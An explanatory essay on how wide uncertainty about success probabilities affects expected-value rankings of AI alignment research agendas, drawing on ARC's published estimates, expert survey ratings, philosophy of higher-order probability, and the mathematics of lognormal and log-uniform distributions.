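# How wide uncertainty about success probability shapes expected-value rankings of AI alignment research agendas

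## Success probability, uncertainty about it, and expected-value rankings

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The work is divided into research agendas, each with a stated technical goal, such as explaining how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Money and skilled researchers are scarce, so funders have to rank agendas. They commonly do so by expected value, which is the benefit an agenda would bring multiplied by the probability that it brings it. *Expert Survey* (2025) used a similar method. It polled researchers in industry, academia and civil society, and ranked 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security by "promise", the product of importance and tractability (how readily extra work yields progress). It reports that nobody had published a quantitative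 ranking of such breadth before.

A tractability score is less exact than a probability, and a strict expected-value ranking needs a probability of success for each agenda. For speculative agendas, a single person's credence (degree of belief) can range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

### What the ranking compares

A success probability is meaningful only if success is defined by a technical goal and a deadline, since a method that arrives after the dangerous systems do is of little use. Paul Christiano specifies both in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, meaning accounts of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour, and hopes to use them to detect and correct misalignment. For him, success requires methods that find such explanations automatically and efficiently, work on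 models trained on real-world data, and predict behaviour that sampling the model's outputs could not reveal. He estimates about a 10% chance of achieving this before broadly superhuman AI makes his team's labour obsolete.

Adoption is the factor people most easily forget. A method reduces no risk if the companies that train the most capable models ignore it. Someone ranking agendas can either count adoption as part of success, which lowers the probability, or leave it out and lower the estimated benefit instead, but doing both counts the same obstacle twice.

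With the success event fixed, the quantity to rank is

score = (p₁ − p₀) × R ÷ C

where p₁ is the probability of success with the extra resources, p₀ the probability without them, R the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if the agenda succeeds, and C the cost. Christiano's own bottom line is a product of this sort before the division by cost: he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. One set of factors that would give his figure is a success that halves the 20% risk (R = 10 percentage points) and present work that adds 4 points to the chance of success, since 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004. Those factors are invented, and his total also includes some smaller routes to impact.

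The difference p₁ − p₀ can be much smaller than p₁. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, points out that if a funder declines to pay for research, someone usually does it later. When there is a deadline, funding the research now adds almost nothing to the chance of success if the later work would still be done in time, but it adds the whole chance if that work would come too late.

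In an earlier post of the same series, Cotton-Barratt models a research problem as a threshold: a certain amount of resources solves it completely and anything less achieves nothing. The threshold is often unknown even to the nearest factor of ten, so he treats it as equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. Raising total effort from z₀ to z₁ then raises the chance of success by log(z₁/z₀) ÷ log(y/x). The essay *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the same result. Suppose an agenda needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years and the field will put in 100 regardless of what the funder does. The chance of success starts at one in three, and another 100 researcher-years add about 10 percentage points. If the plausible range is instead 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, the starting chance is still one in three, but the extra 100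 add only about 5 points.

Cotton-Barratt concludes from the logarithm that errors about difficulty rarely change a cost-effectiveness estimate by more than a factor of about ten. This is reassuring only for problems that might turn out to be easy. A success probability of 1 in 10,000 almost always comes from a suspicion that the approach cannot work at all, or is nowhere near working. Cotton-Barratt's formula has separate factors for those possibilities, so the logarithm does not limit the effect of errors about them.

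### A distribution over a probability

Someone who puts an agenda's chance of success "between 0.01% and 10%" is assigning probabilities to probabilities. It is not obvious what that means, because the agenda will either succeed or fail, and no observation will ever show that the correct number was 3%. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), the computer scientist Judea Pearl answered this difficulty with an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that a range around a probability shows how far the belief would move if certain facts came to light.

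Pearl compares an ordinary coin from the street with one from the basement of a crooked gambler. Most people give both a 50% chance of heads but feel less sure about the gambler's coin. Pearl attaches numbers to that feeling: an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The weighted average is still 50%. The gambler's coin differs because some facts about it are reasonably likely to be true and would shift the bet. Pearl calls such facts contingencies.

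Similarly, an agenda's success probability p is the probability one would assign after learning the relevant facts about how hard the problem is. Christiano names two such facts for ARC. The first is whether every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is whether finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he rates at less than even odds. Uncertainty about such facts gives p a distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% credence that finding explanations is tractable, a 25% chance of delivering in time if it is, and no chance if it isn't. Then p is 25% with credence 0.4 and zero with credence 0.6. The average is 10%, although p itself cannot be 10%.

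Pearl counts an event's causes as contingencies but excludes its consequences. He imagines a hidden bell that will ring if the ordinary coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would settle the question, but learning that it exists makes nobody less confident in the 50%. For an agenda, this rule excludes news of whether it has succeeded, which would push p to 0 or 1 and make every agenda look maximally uncertain. A contingency counts whether or not anyone will learn the facts. Pearl's example is a patient with a 10% chance of cancer who refuses to answer any questions. The refusal guarantees that the doctor's estimate won't change, but it doesn't make the doctor any surer of it.

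The choice of contingencies is partly free, and Pearl repeats de Finetti's warning that a clever choice can produce almost any spread without changing the overall probability. In Pearl's football example, the chance of a win depends on a star player's suspension, the state of the field and a promised bonus. The eight combinations give chances between 40% and 70%, and weighting them by their own probabilities gives an average of 53%. Pearl derives both the average and the spread from the same contingencies, but people who rank speculative agendas often state a range and a typical value, assume the shape of the distribution, and derive the average from those. An arbitrary choice of range, which is harmless in Pearl's procedure, then makes the average arbitrary too.

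Uncertainty about a success probability does not require a second kind of probability. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (1987) argues that one can always replace probabilities of probabilities with an ordinary joint distribution, in this case over the facts and the outcome. Pearl goes further and holds that a causal model of the event already contains everything that probabilities of probabilities were meant to express.

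### Why the mean decides a single bet

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads on one toss. One coin is known to be fair. Another is drawn at random from a bag of two coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that does so two thirds of the time, an example from the blog post *Foundations of higher order probability* (2010). After the draw, the ticket on the second coin is equally likely to be worth $33.33 or $66.67, so before the draw it is worth $50, the same as a ticket on the fair coin. Pearl concludes more generally that no bet on a single event can distinguish a rational person who believes the coin came from the bag from one who believes it is fair.

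The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, gives a reason why a person must use the average and not, say, a cautious low figure. Anyone who departs from the average accepts a set of trades that is certain to lose money. In the bag example, the owner of the drawn coin will learn tomorrow which coin it is, and will then price a ticket that pays $1 on heads at either 33 or 67 cents. Today the owner thinks both prices equally likely but values the ticket at 60 cents. A trader sells the owner the ticket for 60 cents and spends 50 cents of that on side bets with the owner, which pay 33 cents if tomorrow's price is 33 and 67 cents if it is 67. Either way, the side bets pay exactly enough to buy the ticket back, and the trader keeps 10 cents. The owner can rule out a sure loss only by pricing the ticket today at 50 cents, the average of the two possible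 prices.

Skyrms also applies the old suspicion about probabilities of probabilities to ordinary probabilities instead. Tomorrow's price is a public fact that we will learn tomorrow, whereas we may never learn whether the underlying proposition is true. Alignment agendas are a fair example, since people could dispute indefinitely whether a technique averted a catastrophe.

For a funder who makes one grant with a fixed payoff, then, the expected benefit is the mean of p times that payoff, and two agendas with the same mean rank equally however different their ranges. The rule holds under conditions that real funding often breaks:

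- There is one attempt. Toss the coin from the bag twice and the chance of two heads is 28%, against 25% for a fair coin, because both tosses share the same unknown bias.
- Nobody learns anything on the way that could change the decision. Christiano expects a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if ARC's bet has failed, which would let a funder stop early.
- The funder does not mind uncertainty as such. Some people would pay to exchange the gambler's coin for the ordinary one, and the rule gives them no reason to.

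A fixed payoff also means a payoff that does not depend on p. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a sealed box that is equally likely to hold a nearly impossible puzzle worth $1,000 or a trivial one worth $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, which suggests an expected reward of $250 (the essay mistakenly gives a figure ten times larger). The true expected reward is about $1, because the puzzle with the large prize is almost never solved. Alignment agendas can have the same structure. If an agenda works mainly in worlds where alignment is easy, and those worlds were already fairly safe, multiplying its average chance of success by its average benefit overrates it. The same calculation underrates a backup plan that stays promising where standard methods fail.

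### Mean, median and upper tail

The mean is the average of the possible values of p, each weighted by its credence. The median is the value with half the credence on either side, and it is usually what people have in mind when they give a typical guess. The two can differ greatly. For example, a bag might hold nine coins that land heads 1% of the time and one that lands heads 41% of the time. The median is 1%, but a randomly drawn coin has a 5% chance of landing heads, so a bet on heads is worth as much as it would be with a coin known to land heads 5% of the time.

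Small probabilities are easiest to handle in factors of ten, or decades. The range from 0.01% to 10% spans three decades, and a log-uniform distribution over it gives each one a third of the credence, so p is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of p is normally distributed. Credence on this log scale is concentrated around the median, and p is as likely to be at least five times the median as at most a fifth of it. The distribution's width, or spread, is σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of p.

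The upper tail of a distribution over the success probability p is its highest few per cent. Statisticians call a distribution "heavy-tailed" only if it has no upper limit and its tail thins out more slowly than an exponential curve. No distribution over p meets that definition, because p cannot exceed 1. The term applies to success probabilities only loosely, when credence spans several orders of magnitude and the values in the top few per cent of the distribution are tens of times the median.

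### Agendas A and B

Suppose two hypothetical agendas cost the same, would reduce risk by the same amount if they succeeded, and would not go ahead without the grant. Then p₀ is zero and the ranking depends on p alone. Agenda A is modest, and its backer is 90% sure that p lies between 1% and 5%. Agenda B is speculative, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 10%. In both cases, 5% of the credence lies below the range and 5% above it, and the median is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale (the square root of the product of the two ends).

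| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% credence range for p | 1% to 5% | 0.01% to 10% |
| Median p | 2.24% | 0.32% |
| Width of the range in decades | 0.7 | 3 |
| Spread σ, if lognormal | 0.49 | 2.10 |

A's median success probability, 2.24%, is seven times B's. If B's distribution is lognormal, there is only about an 18% chance that its success probability exceeds 2.24%. B can still have the higher expected value if its success probability is far enough above 2.24% in those cases.

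## Published estimates of how likely alignment agendas are to succeed

Researchers seldom publish a probability that their own agenda will succeed. Christiano is an exception: he gives a figure of about 10% for ARC and explains the beliefs behind it. The rest of the published evidence consists of agreement scores for whole research areas, estimates of what particular grants were worth, and opinions about how hard alignment is overall. This evidence doesn't directly give the probability that an agenda will succeed, but it gives some idea of how wide a reasonable credence distribution over that probability might be.

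### Two bets and a 10% estimate

ARC plans to use its explanations to predict what a network will do in new situations, and then to train the network against those predictions. The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and Christiano is confident that this is true. His evidence is that experiments such as simulating billiard balls or counting prime numbers often give surprising results, and in nearly every case someone has eventually analysed the system well enough to predict them. He sees neural networks as far more complex than such systems but not different in kind.

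Christiano gives less than even odds to the other bet, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and could usually explain them by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, now finds much more complex behaviours, and he hopes it can also find explanations for them.

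If success requires both bets to pay off, and the credence that both do is below 50%, then an overall chance of 10% implies that the chance of success if both pay off is above 20%. That chance is 22% if the credence is 45%, and 67% if the credence is 15%. Christiano's 10% is consistent with either reading because he gives a single number with no range, but the two readings have very different upper tails.

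A more detailed account of the plan shows how a range could become very wide. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC, speaking only for himself, lists four necessary ingredients and one optional one:

- Estimators that predict a network's behaviour from its weights. For one simple kind of network with random weights, ARC can already estimate the average output more cheaply than by running the network on many inputs.
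- Tools that detect the structure a network acquires in training and feed it to the estimators. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.
- A way to handle real-world data, on which ARC has spent very little time.
- A mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward, which he considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

He attaches no probabilities to these ingredients. If, for illustration, each of the four has the same chance of working once the ones before it are in place, an overall chance of 10% requires 56% per ingredient, 1% requires 32%, and 0.01% requires 10%. Two people who put each step at 56% and 10% will therefore differ by a factor of 1,000 in their overall estimates. The list doesn't match Christiano's goals exactly, since his definition of success excludes deciding what behaviour to reward, but the overall estimate for any agenda with several unsolved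 steps is just as sensitive to the estimates for each step.

Christiano runs ARC and published the 10% estimate in a post that also recruits staff, so he is hardly a neutral judge. In replies to readers, he writes that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining how a small chess-evaluation network works might be about half of the way to explaining a large language model. A theoretical researcher who left ARC in January 2025 has written that he became very sceptical of the agenda but saw a decent chance that some useful empirical technique would come out of it, which is a different and easier kind of success. Christiano considers ARC significantly more likely to work than ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks so thoroughly that developers could train against the results. This implies that he would put interpretability below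 10%, but he doesn't give a figure.

### From 10% to a smaller takeover risk

To calculate Christiano's cut in takeover risk from 20% to 19.6% using a 10% chance of success, we also need R, the reduction in risk if ARC succeeds, and p₁ − p₀, the part of the 10% that depends on doing the work now. He describes the reduction as large and the contribution of present work as significant, but doesn't give a number for either.

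If the whole reduction of 0.4 percentage points came through ARC's ambitious goals, R multiplied by p₁ − p₀ would equal 0.4 points. Present work can add at most the full 10 points to the chance of success, so R would be at least 4 points. Success can remove at most the full 20% risk, so present work would add at least 2 points to the chance of success. Each factor could therefore vary fivefold without changing the 0.4-point estimate, and by more if the smaller routes to impact account for much of it.

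Christiano also guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and he presents ARC as the best single backup for that case. He told a commenter that "break down" means developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. Takeover could also happen in the other 70–80% of cases if developers apply workable methods badly, which Christiano calls one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If half of the 20% takeover risk comes from such bad implementation, and ARC's success would do nothing about it, then R is at most 10 points and present work has to add at least 4 points to the chance of success.

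Several objections in the comments also concern the value of success, not its probability. One commenter thinks that no current alignment technique has much chance of working on far more capable systems, since most are ordinary reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards. If that is right, current techniques will almost certainly break down, and a backup is worth up to four times as much as it would be with a 25% chance of breakdown. Other commenters give reasons to value success less. One argues that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the circumstances, so a complete explanation of the model's computation might still not reveal which behaviours matter. Another warns that a compact explanation of how an AI performs some feat could help developers build more efficient AI systems.

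### Ratings in place of probabilities

For most agendas, the closest thing to a published estimate is a rating. *Expert Survey*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked respondents how much they agreed with two statements about each research area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

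The organisers invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew, so most areas had only a handful of raters, and 76 of the 105 areas had at least three ratings on both questions. The scores below cover the top-ranked area, forecasting what new abilities models gain as they grow, and four areas closer to alignment researchers' agendas.

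| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 |
| Formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification) | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 54 |
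| Feature and circuit analysis (finding the parts of a network that do a given job) | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |

The samples are so small that one person's answer can change the ranking. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have dropped to sixth place.

The scale is a bigger problem for anyone who wants probabilities. Average tractability across all 76 areas runs from 2.33 to 4.33, a gap of two points. That gap would mean a hundredfold difference in the chance of success if each step stood for a factor of ten, but only 20 percentage points if each step stood for ten. The respondents never said which they had in mind, and probably few of them had either. A rater who thinks an agenda has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 0.01% chance can both tick "disagree".

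They could also both tick "agree", because the tractability statement is about progress rather than a finished solution. Ten million dollars might produce measurable advances in formal verification even if a proof that covers a frontier model is almost certainly unachievable. *Expert Survey* also acknowledges a bias in the opposite direction, because a two-year horizon and a modest budget count against research that needs more time or money. Both biases matter most for speculative agendas.

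The survey does record disagreement between raters. Twelve people rated the tractability of building verifiable and robust AI architectures, and their answers had a variance of 2.97. Answers spread evenly over the five options would have a variance of 2, so the raters must have leaned towards the two ends of the scale. Ratings of the importance of feature and circuit analysis had a variance of 2.95. For monitoring AI agents, the variance was 0.5 or less on both importance and tractability. People who know the more foundational areas evidently disagree widely about some of them, but raters could only record their own uncertainty by choosing "don't know".

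### Ranges for past grants

An older and much smaller exercise did collect ranges. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers how valuable nine grants from Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety research, had turned out to be relative to one another. The participants gave ranges such as "1 to 10", which the software read as a lognormal distribution with 90% of the credence between the two numbers. They made estimates both by comparing pairs of grants and by arranging the grants in a tree and comparing them, through intermediate reference grants, with a year of Christiano's work. They then settled on a best guess, and most met for an hour's discussion before giving final estimates.

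Sempere was surprised that, in many cases, one person's two initial ranges for the same grant did not overlap. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one of them misses the true value. A well-calibrated 90% range misses it one time in ten, so two such ranges should fail to overlap at most a fifth of the time. Many of the ranges were therefore probably too narrow, or the two methods led people to estimate different things. Sempere thought the ranges were too narrow, since many spanned only about one order of magnitude, and suggested that some participants may have estimated an expected value instead of the spread of possible values he wanted.

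The final ranges overlapped more, but Sempere treats this as only weak evidence of accuracy because group pressure can also produce it. The ranges also differed greatly in width. For one grant, one participant gave a range of 0.1 to 1,000, which spans four orders of magnitude, while another gave 48 to 90, about a quarter of an order of magnitude. A third range, −16 to 54, included the possibility that the grant had done harm, which a lognormal distribution cannot represent. People who had read the same briefing on the grants therefore disagreed about both the value and how uncertain to be about it.

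These were values of grants, several of them for policy work or training, and a value has more sources of uncertainty than a success probability. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how people state ranges than about how wide credences over p should be. A commenter on the experiment raised a problem that also applies to p. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a research direction is misguided and useless, should they multiply the whole range by 0.2, or keep the range and put 80% of their credence at zero? In Pearl's terms, the question is whether the soundness of the direction counts as a contingency. Both methods give the same mean, but multiplying leaves the width of the range in decades unchanged, while adding credence at zero moves the median to zero. A reader who has only the median and the range, and assumes a lognormal shape, will therefore reconstruct quite different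 means from the same belief, depending on which method was used.

### Beliefs about how hard alignment is

Much of the uncertainty about any single agenda comes from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be, from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open problem in mathematics) to impossible. The essay *How hard a problem is alignment* converts the middle three into person-years of work. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to and including Apollo took 3.3 to 3.7 million. For P versus NP, the essay's guess is 6,000 to 60,000, which is fewer than Apollo, but money can't easily buy this work because so few people can do it. Alignment has so far had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, and the essay's guess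 is that 10–20% of the work is done.

Most of the essay's person-year figures came from AI chatbots, which did not always agree. One ChatGPT estimate of the work done so far on alignment was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, and one from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700. The figures are good enough only for comparing orders of magnitude.

On that comparison, the amount of work needed is uncertain by a factor of more than 200, but this alone does not make the chance of success equally uncertain. Suppose, following Cotton-Barratt, that the amount needed is uniformly distributed on a log scale between 15,000 and 3.7 million person-years. A field that reaches 30,000 person-years before the deadline then has a 13% chance of success, and one that reaches 100,000 has a 34% chance. The second field does more than three times as much work, but its chance of success is less than three times as high.

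The P versus NP mark matters more, because it reflects a different belief about what kind of problem alignment is. The essay argues that people who place alignment there tend to think that solving it requires an abstract idea almost nobody is working on, and that much of the current work will contribute nothing to controlling superhuman systems. The essay finds this view a little implausible and expects alignment to resemble aviation or nuclear safety, where engineers add many layers of precautions. Someone might give an incremental agenda a 10% chance of success if alignment is like aviation safety and a 0.01% chance if it needs a missing idea. If they haven't decided between these two views, their credence distribution spans three orders of magnitude. The same reasoning can favour an agenda such as ARC's, which aims to find a new method and might be more useful if the standard ones fail.

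### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

A thousandfold range of probabilities can reflect one person's uncertainty or disagreement among people who are each confident. Published numbers mostly show disagreement between people, and they concern broader questions than whether an agenda will succeed. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the probabilities of an AI catastrophe stated by the leaders of five AI companies: 25%; 20%; "non-zero" and above 5%; about 2%; and about 0%. Even without the last figure, the highest is more than ten times the lowest. But none of the leaders expresses uncertainty about their own estimate, and the one who states 2% may be as sure as the one who states 25%.

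A person's uncertainty is easier to see when they change their mind. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. By de Finetti's standard, the 40–50% range was much too narrow, though Dalrymple may have meant it only as a rounded guess. Christiano's 20–30% for the breakdown of existing methods is the same kind of range, which he offered as a guess without saying what would change it.

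None of these people gives a range for the success probability of a particular agenda. The range of three orders of magnitude for agenda B is therefore an assumption, but a plausible one, because p varies greatly with the chance assigned to each unsolved step and with one's view of what kind of problem alignment is. A funder who is personally undecided between such views can use the wide distribution directly. A funder who has instead collected estimates of 10% from an agenda's director and 0.01% from a critic must first decide how much weight to give each before calculating a mean.

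## How the upper tail sets the mean

Agenda B's 90% range runs from 0.01% to 10%, so 5% of the credence lies above a success probability of 10%. That 5% adds at least 0.05 × 10% = 0.5 percentage points to the mean, whatever the distribution's shape. The half of the credence below the median of 0.32% adds at most 0.16 points. B's mean is therefore higher than its median. How much higher depends on the shape, and the calculation is easiest for the lognormal and the log-uniform.

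### The mean of a lognormal distribution

In a normal distribution, the 5th and 95th percentiles each lie 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, which puts them 3.29 standard deviations apart. If p is lognormal, this holds for its natural logarithm, and the spread follows from the stated range:

σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29

For A, σ is ln(5) ÷ 3.29 = 0.49. For B it is ln(1,000) ÷ 3.29 = 2.10.

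The mean of a lognormal lies above its median because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are unequal in absolute terms. If p is equally likely to be ten times the median or a tenth of it, the average of the two values is about five times the median. To get the exact figure, write p as median × exp(σZ), where exp(x) is e to the power x and Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of Z at a point z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the contribution of that point to the mean of p is proportional to

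exp(σz) × exp(−z²/2) = exp(σ²/2) × exp(−(z − σ)²/2)

Multiplying out the square confirms that the two sides are equal. The second factor on the right is the original bell curve moved σ units to the right. Moving a curve doesn't change the area under it, so adding up the contributions of all points leaves only the constant:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

For A, the multiplier is 1.13 and the mean is 2.52%. For B, the multiplier is 9.07 and the mean is 2.87%.

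The multiplier grows quickly because σ is squared inside an exponential. A 90% range of one decade gives a mean 1.3 times the median, two decades give 2.7 times, three give 9 times and four give 50 times. When the range is narrow, the mean and median barely differ. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, on methods used by the European Food Safety Authority, fits lognormals in much the same way, from any two percentiles. Its example of children's exposure to melamine, a contaminant, has as one input a concentration with a median of 3,093 mg/kg and a 96.5th percentile of 3,728 mg/kg. These imply a σ of about 0.10 and a mean only half a per cent above the median.

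### What the stated range and typical value mean

According to *Input Types*, Guesstimate treats a lognormal range as a 90% range, as does the software in Sempere's experiment. Someone who types "0.01% to 10%" may have a different interval in mind, and for a range that wide, the difference has a large effect on the mean.

| Share of credence inside the stated range | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|
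| 95% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 12% |

Few people can tell whether their own range covers 80% or 95% of their credence, yet B's mean is eight times higher if the range covers 80%. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, says that experts asked for their 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to their 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. If A's backer did this, A's corrected mean is 4.6%. The same correction puts B's mean far above 100%, which is impossible for a probability, so a lognormal cannot describe a belief that wide.

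A reported typical value is also ambiguous, because it could be the median or the mean. Britton and colleagues take a component with a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours and raise its error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, from 3 to 9. If 50 is the median, the mean rises from 62.5 to 122. If 50 is the mean, it stays at 50 and the median falls from 40 to 20. In their hypothetical choice between a proven design and a redundant replacement, which option is safer depends on which reading the analyst adopts. They recommend treating the reported figure as the median by default and plotting the resulting curve before trusting it.

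That default is less obviously right for alignment agendas. A funder who says that B has "about a 0.3% chance" might mean that most of the plausible values are near 0.3%. In that case, 0.3% is roughly the median, and the lognormal mean is nine times higher. But the funder might instead mean that 0.3% is the probability at which they would bet. Skyrms's argument shows that a coherent betting price is already the mean, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by nine because the funder feels very unsure about it. With a mean of 0.32% and B's spread, the median would be only 0.035%.

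The opposite mistake, using medians where the calculation needs means, has a long history in nuclear safety. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, pointed out that analysts customarily described accident probabilities by their medians, and that it is incorrect to add these to get the overall chance of a core melt. The error is substantial when the uncertainties are large. Similarly, for a funder with ten agendas like B, the medians add up to 0.03 and the means add up to 0.29, which is the expected number of successes.

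### How much of the mean comes from the top few per cent

The derivation of the lognormal mean also shows which values of p produce it. The contributions to the mean follow a bell curve centred on σ, while the credence follows one centred on zero. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve that leaves a fraction q above it, so that z = 1.645 for the top 5%. The share of the mean that comes from the top fraction q is the area of the moved curve above z:

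share of the mean = Φ(σ − z)

Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For B's top 5%, the formula gives Φ(2.10 − 1.645) = Φ(0.455), or about 68%.

| Top fraction of credence | Share of A's mean | Share of B's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 21% | 79% |
| 5% | 12% | 68% |
| 1% | 3% | 41% |

Economists use the same mathematics to measure inequality. A Lorenz curve shows what share of total income goes to the poorest x per cent of people, and the lognormal version appears in *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (2014) and *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019). Subtracting the share of the poorest 95% from 1 gives the share of the richest 5%, which is the formula above. The second paper notes that the curve depends only on σ, so B's top 5% would still supply 68% of the mean if every value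 of p were ten times smaller.

The same paper's formula gives a Gini coefficient of 0.27 for A and 0.86 for B. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has nearly all of it.

*A Simple Formula for Calculating the “Mass Density” of a Lognormally Distributed Characteristic* (Finkel, 1990) applies this kind of calculation to risk analysis, covering both quantities that vary between people and fixed but uncertain quantities. In Finkel's example, exposures to a toxic substance have a σ of 2, and the most exposed 2.3% of people receive half of the total exposure. B is slightly more extreme. Half of its mean comes from the top 1.8% of credence, where the agenda's chance of success is more than 26%. The lognormal also places a little credence on impossible values above 100%.

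This determines which evidence could change B's expected value. If a critic proved that B cannot work in any of the cases in the lower half of the distribution, so that p is zero there, the mean would fall only from 2.87% to 2.82%. A much narrower argument that lowered the chance of p exceeding 26% from 1.8% to 0.9% could remove a quarter of the mean. People's judgements are probably least reliable for such cases, since a 1.8% credence should be right about once in 56 similar judgements, and nobody has a record of that many comparable agendas.

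### The mean of a log-uniform distribution

A log-uniform distribution assumes less about the middle of the range than a lognormal does, and it gives no probability to values outside its two limits. *Log Uniform Law*, from the documentation for uncertainty software made by the French nuclear research agency CEA, recommends it for quantities that vary by large factors. The density at p is 1 ÷ (p × ln(b/a)) between a lower limit a and an upper limit b.

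To find the mean, multiply each value of p by its density and add up the results. The two p's cancel, leaving the constant 1 ÷ ln(b/a), so every percentage point of the range contributes the same amount to the mean. Multiplying that constant by the width of the range gives

mean = (b − a) ÷ ln(b/a)

If credence is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, the mean is 9.99% ÷ ln(1,000) = 1.45%, between four and five times the median of 0.32%. Each tenfold range holds a third of the credence and contributes to the mean in proportion to its width. The range from 1% to 10% is 9 percentage points wide, compared with 0.9 points for the middle range and 0.09 for the bottom one, so it supplies 90% of the mean.

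The top 5% of credence covers values of p between 7.1% and 10% and supplies only 29% of the mean, compared with 68% for the lognormal. Part of the difference comes from treating 0.01% and 10% as hard limits. If these values are instead the 5th and 95th percentiles, as in the definition of B, the limits must be about 0.007% and 15%. The mean then rises to 1.9%, which is still only two thirds of the lognormal mean for the same stated range.

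### Sensitivity to each end of the range

The two ends of a stated range for p have very different effects on the mean, even if the person who stated it thought equally hard about both. In the table below, the ends are hard limits for the log-uniform distribution and the 5th and 95th percentiles for the lognormal.

| Range for p | Log-uniform mean | Lognormal mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 10% | 1.45% | 2.9% |
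| 0.001% to 10% | 1.09% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001% to 10% | 0.87% | 14% |
| 0.01% to 20% | 2.63% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% to 50% | 5.87% | 20% |

In the log-uniform case, lowering the bottom end a hundredfold cuts the mean by 40%, while raising the top end only fivefold quadruples it. Lowering the bottom end barely changes the width b − a, but it raises the logarithm from 6.9 to 11.5 because the same credence is spread over five orders of magnitude instead of three. Raising the top end makes the range five times as wide and increases the logarithm only to 8.5. Arguing over whether the pessimistic case is one in ten thousand or one in a million is therefore worth much less effort than arguing over whether the optimistic case is 10% or 50%.

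The lognormal column contains a result that few people would expect. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.01% to 0.001% raises the mean from 2.9% to 5.0%, even though the person has only become more pessimistic about the bad case. A lognormal is symmetrical on the log scale, so a lower 5th percentile with the same 95th percentile implies a larger σ, and a larger σ stretches the tail above the 95th percentile as well. The median does fall, from 0.32% to 0.1%, but the multiplier rises from 9 to 50. (The largest means in the column also depend heavily on impossible values above 100%.)

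Lowering a, the bottom end of the 90% range, raises the mean when the range is wide enough. The logarithm of the mean is the average of ln a and ln b, plus σ²/2. Lowering ln a by a small amount reduces the first term by half that amount and raises the second by σ/3.29 times that amount. The second effect is larger when σ exceeds 1.645, which corresponds to a 90% range wider than a factor of about 220. B's range spans a factor of 1,000, so lowering its bottom end slightly raises its mean. A's range spans only a factor of 5, and lowering its bottom end from 1% to 0.5% reduces its mean from 2.5% to 2.0%.

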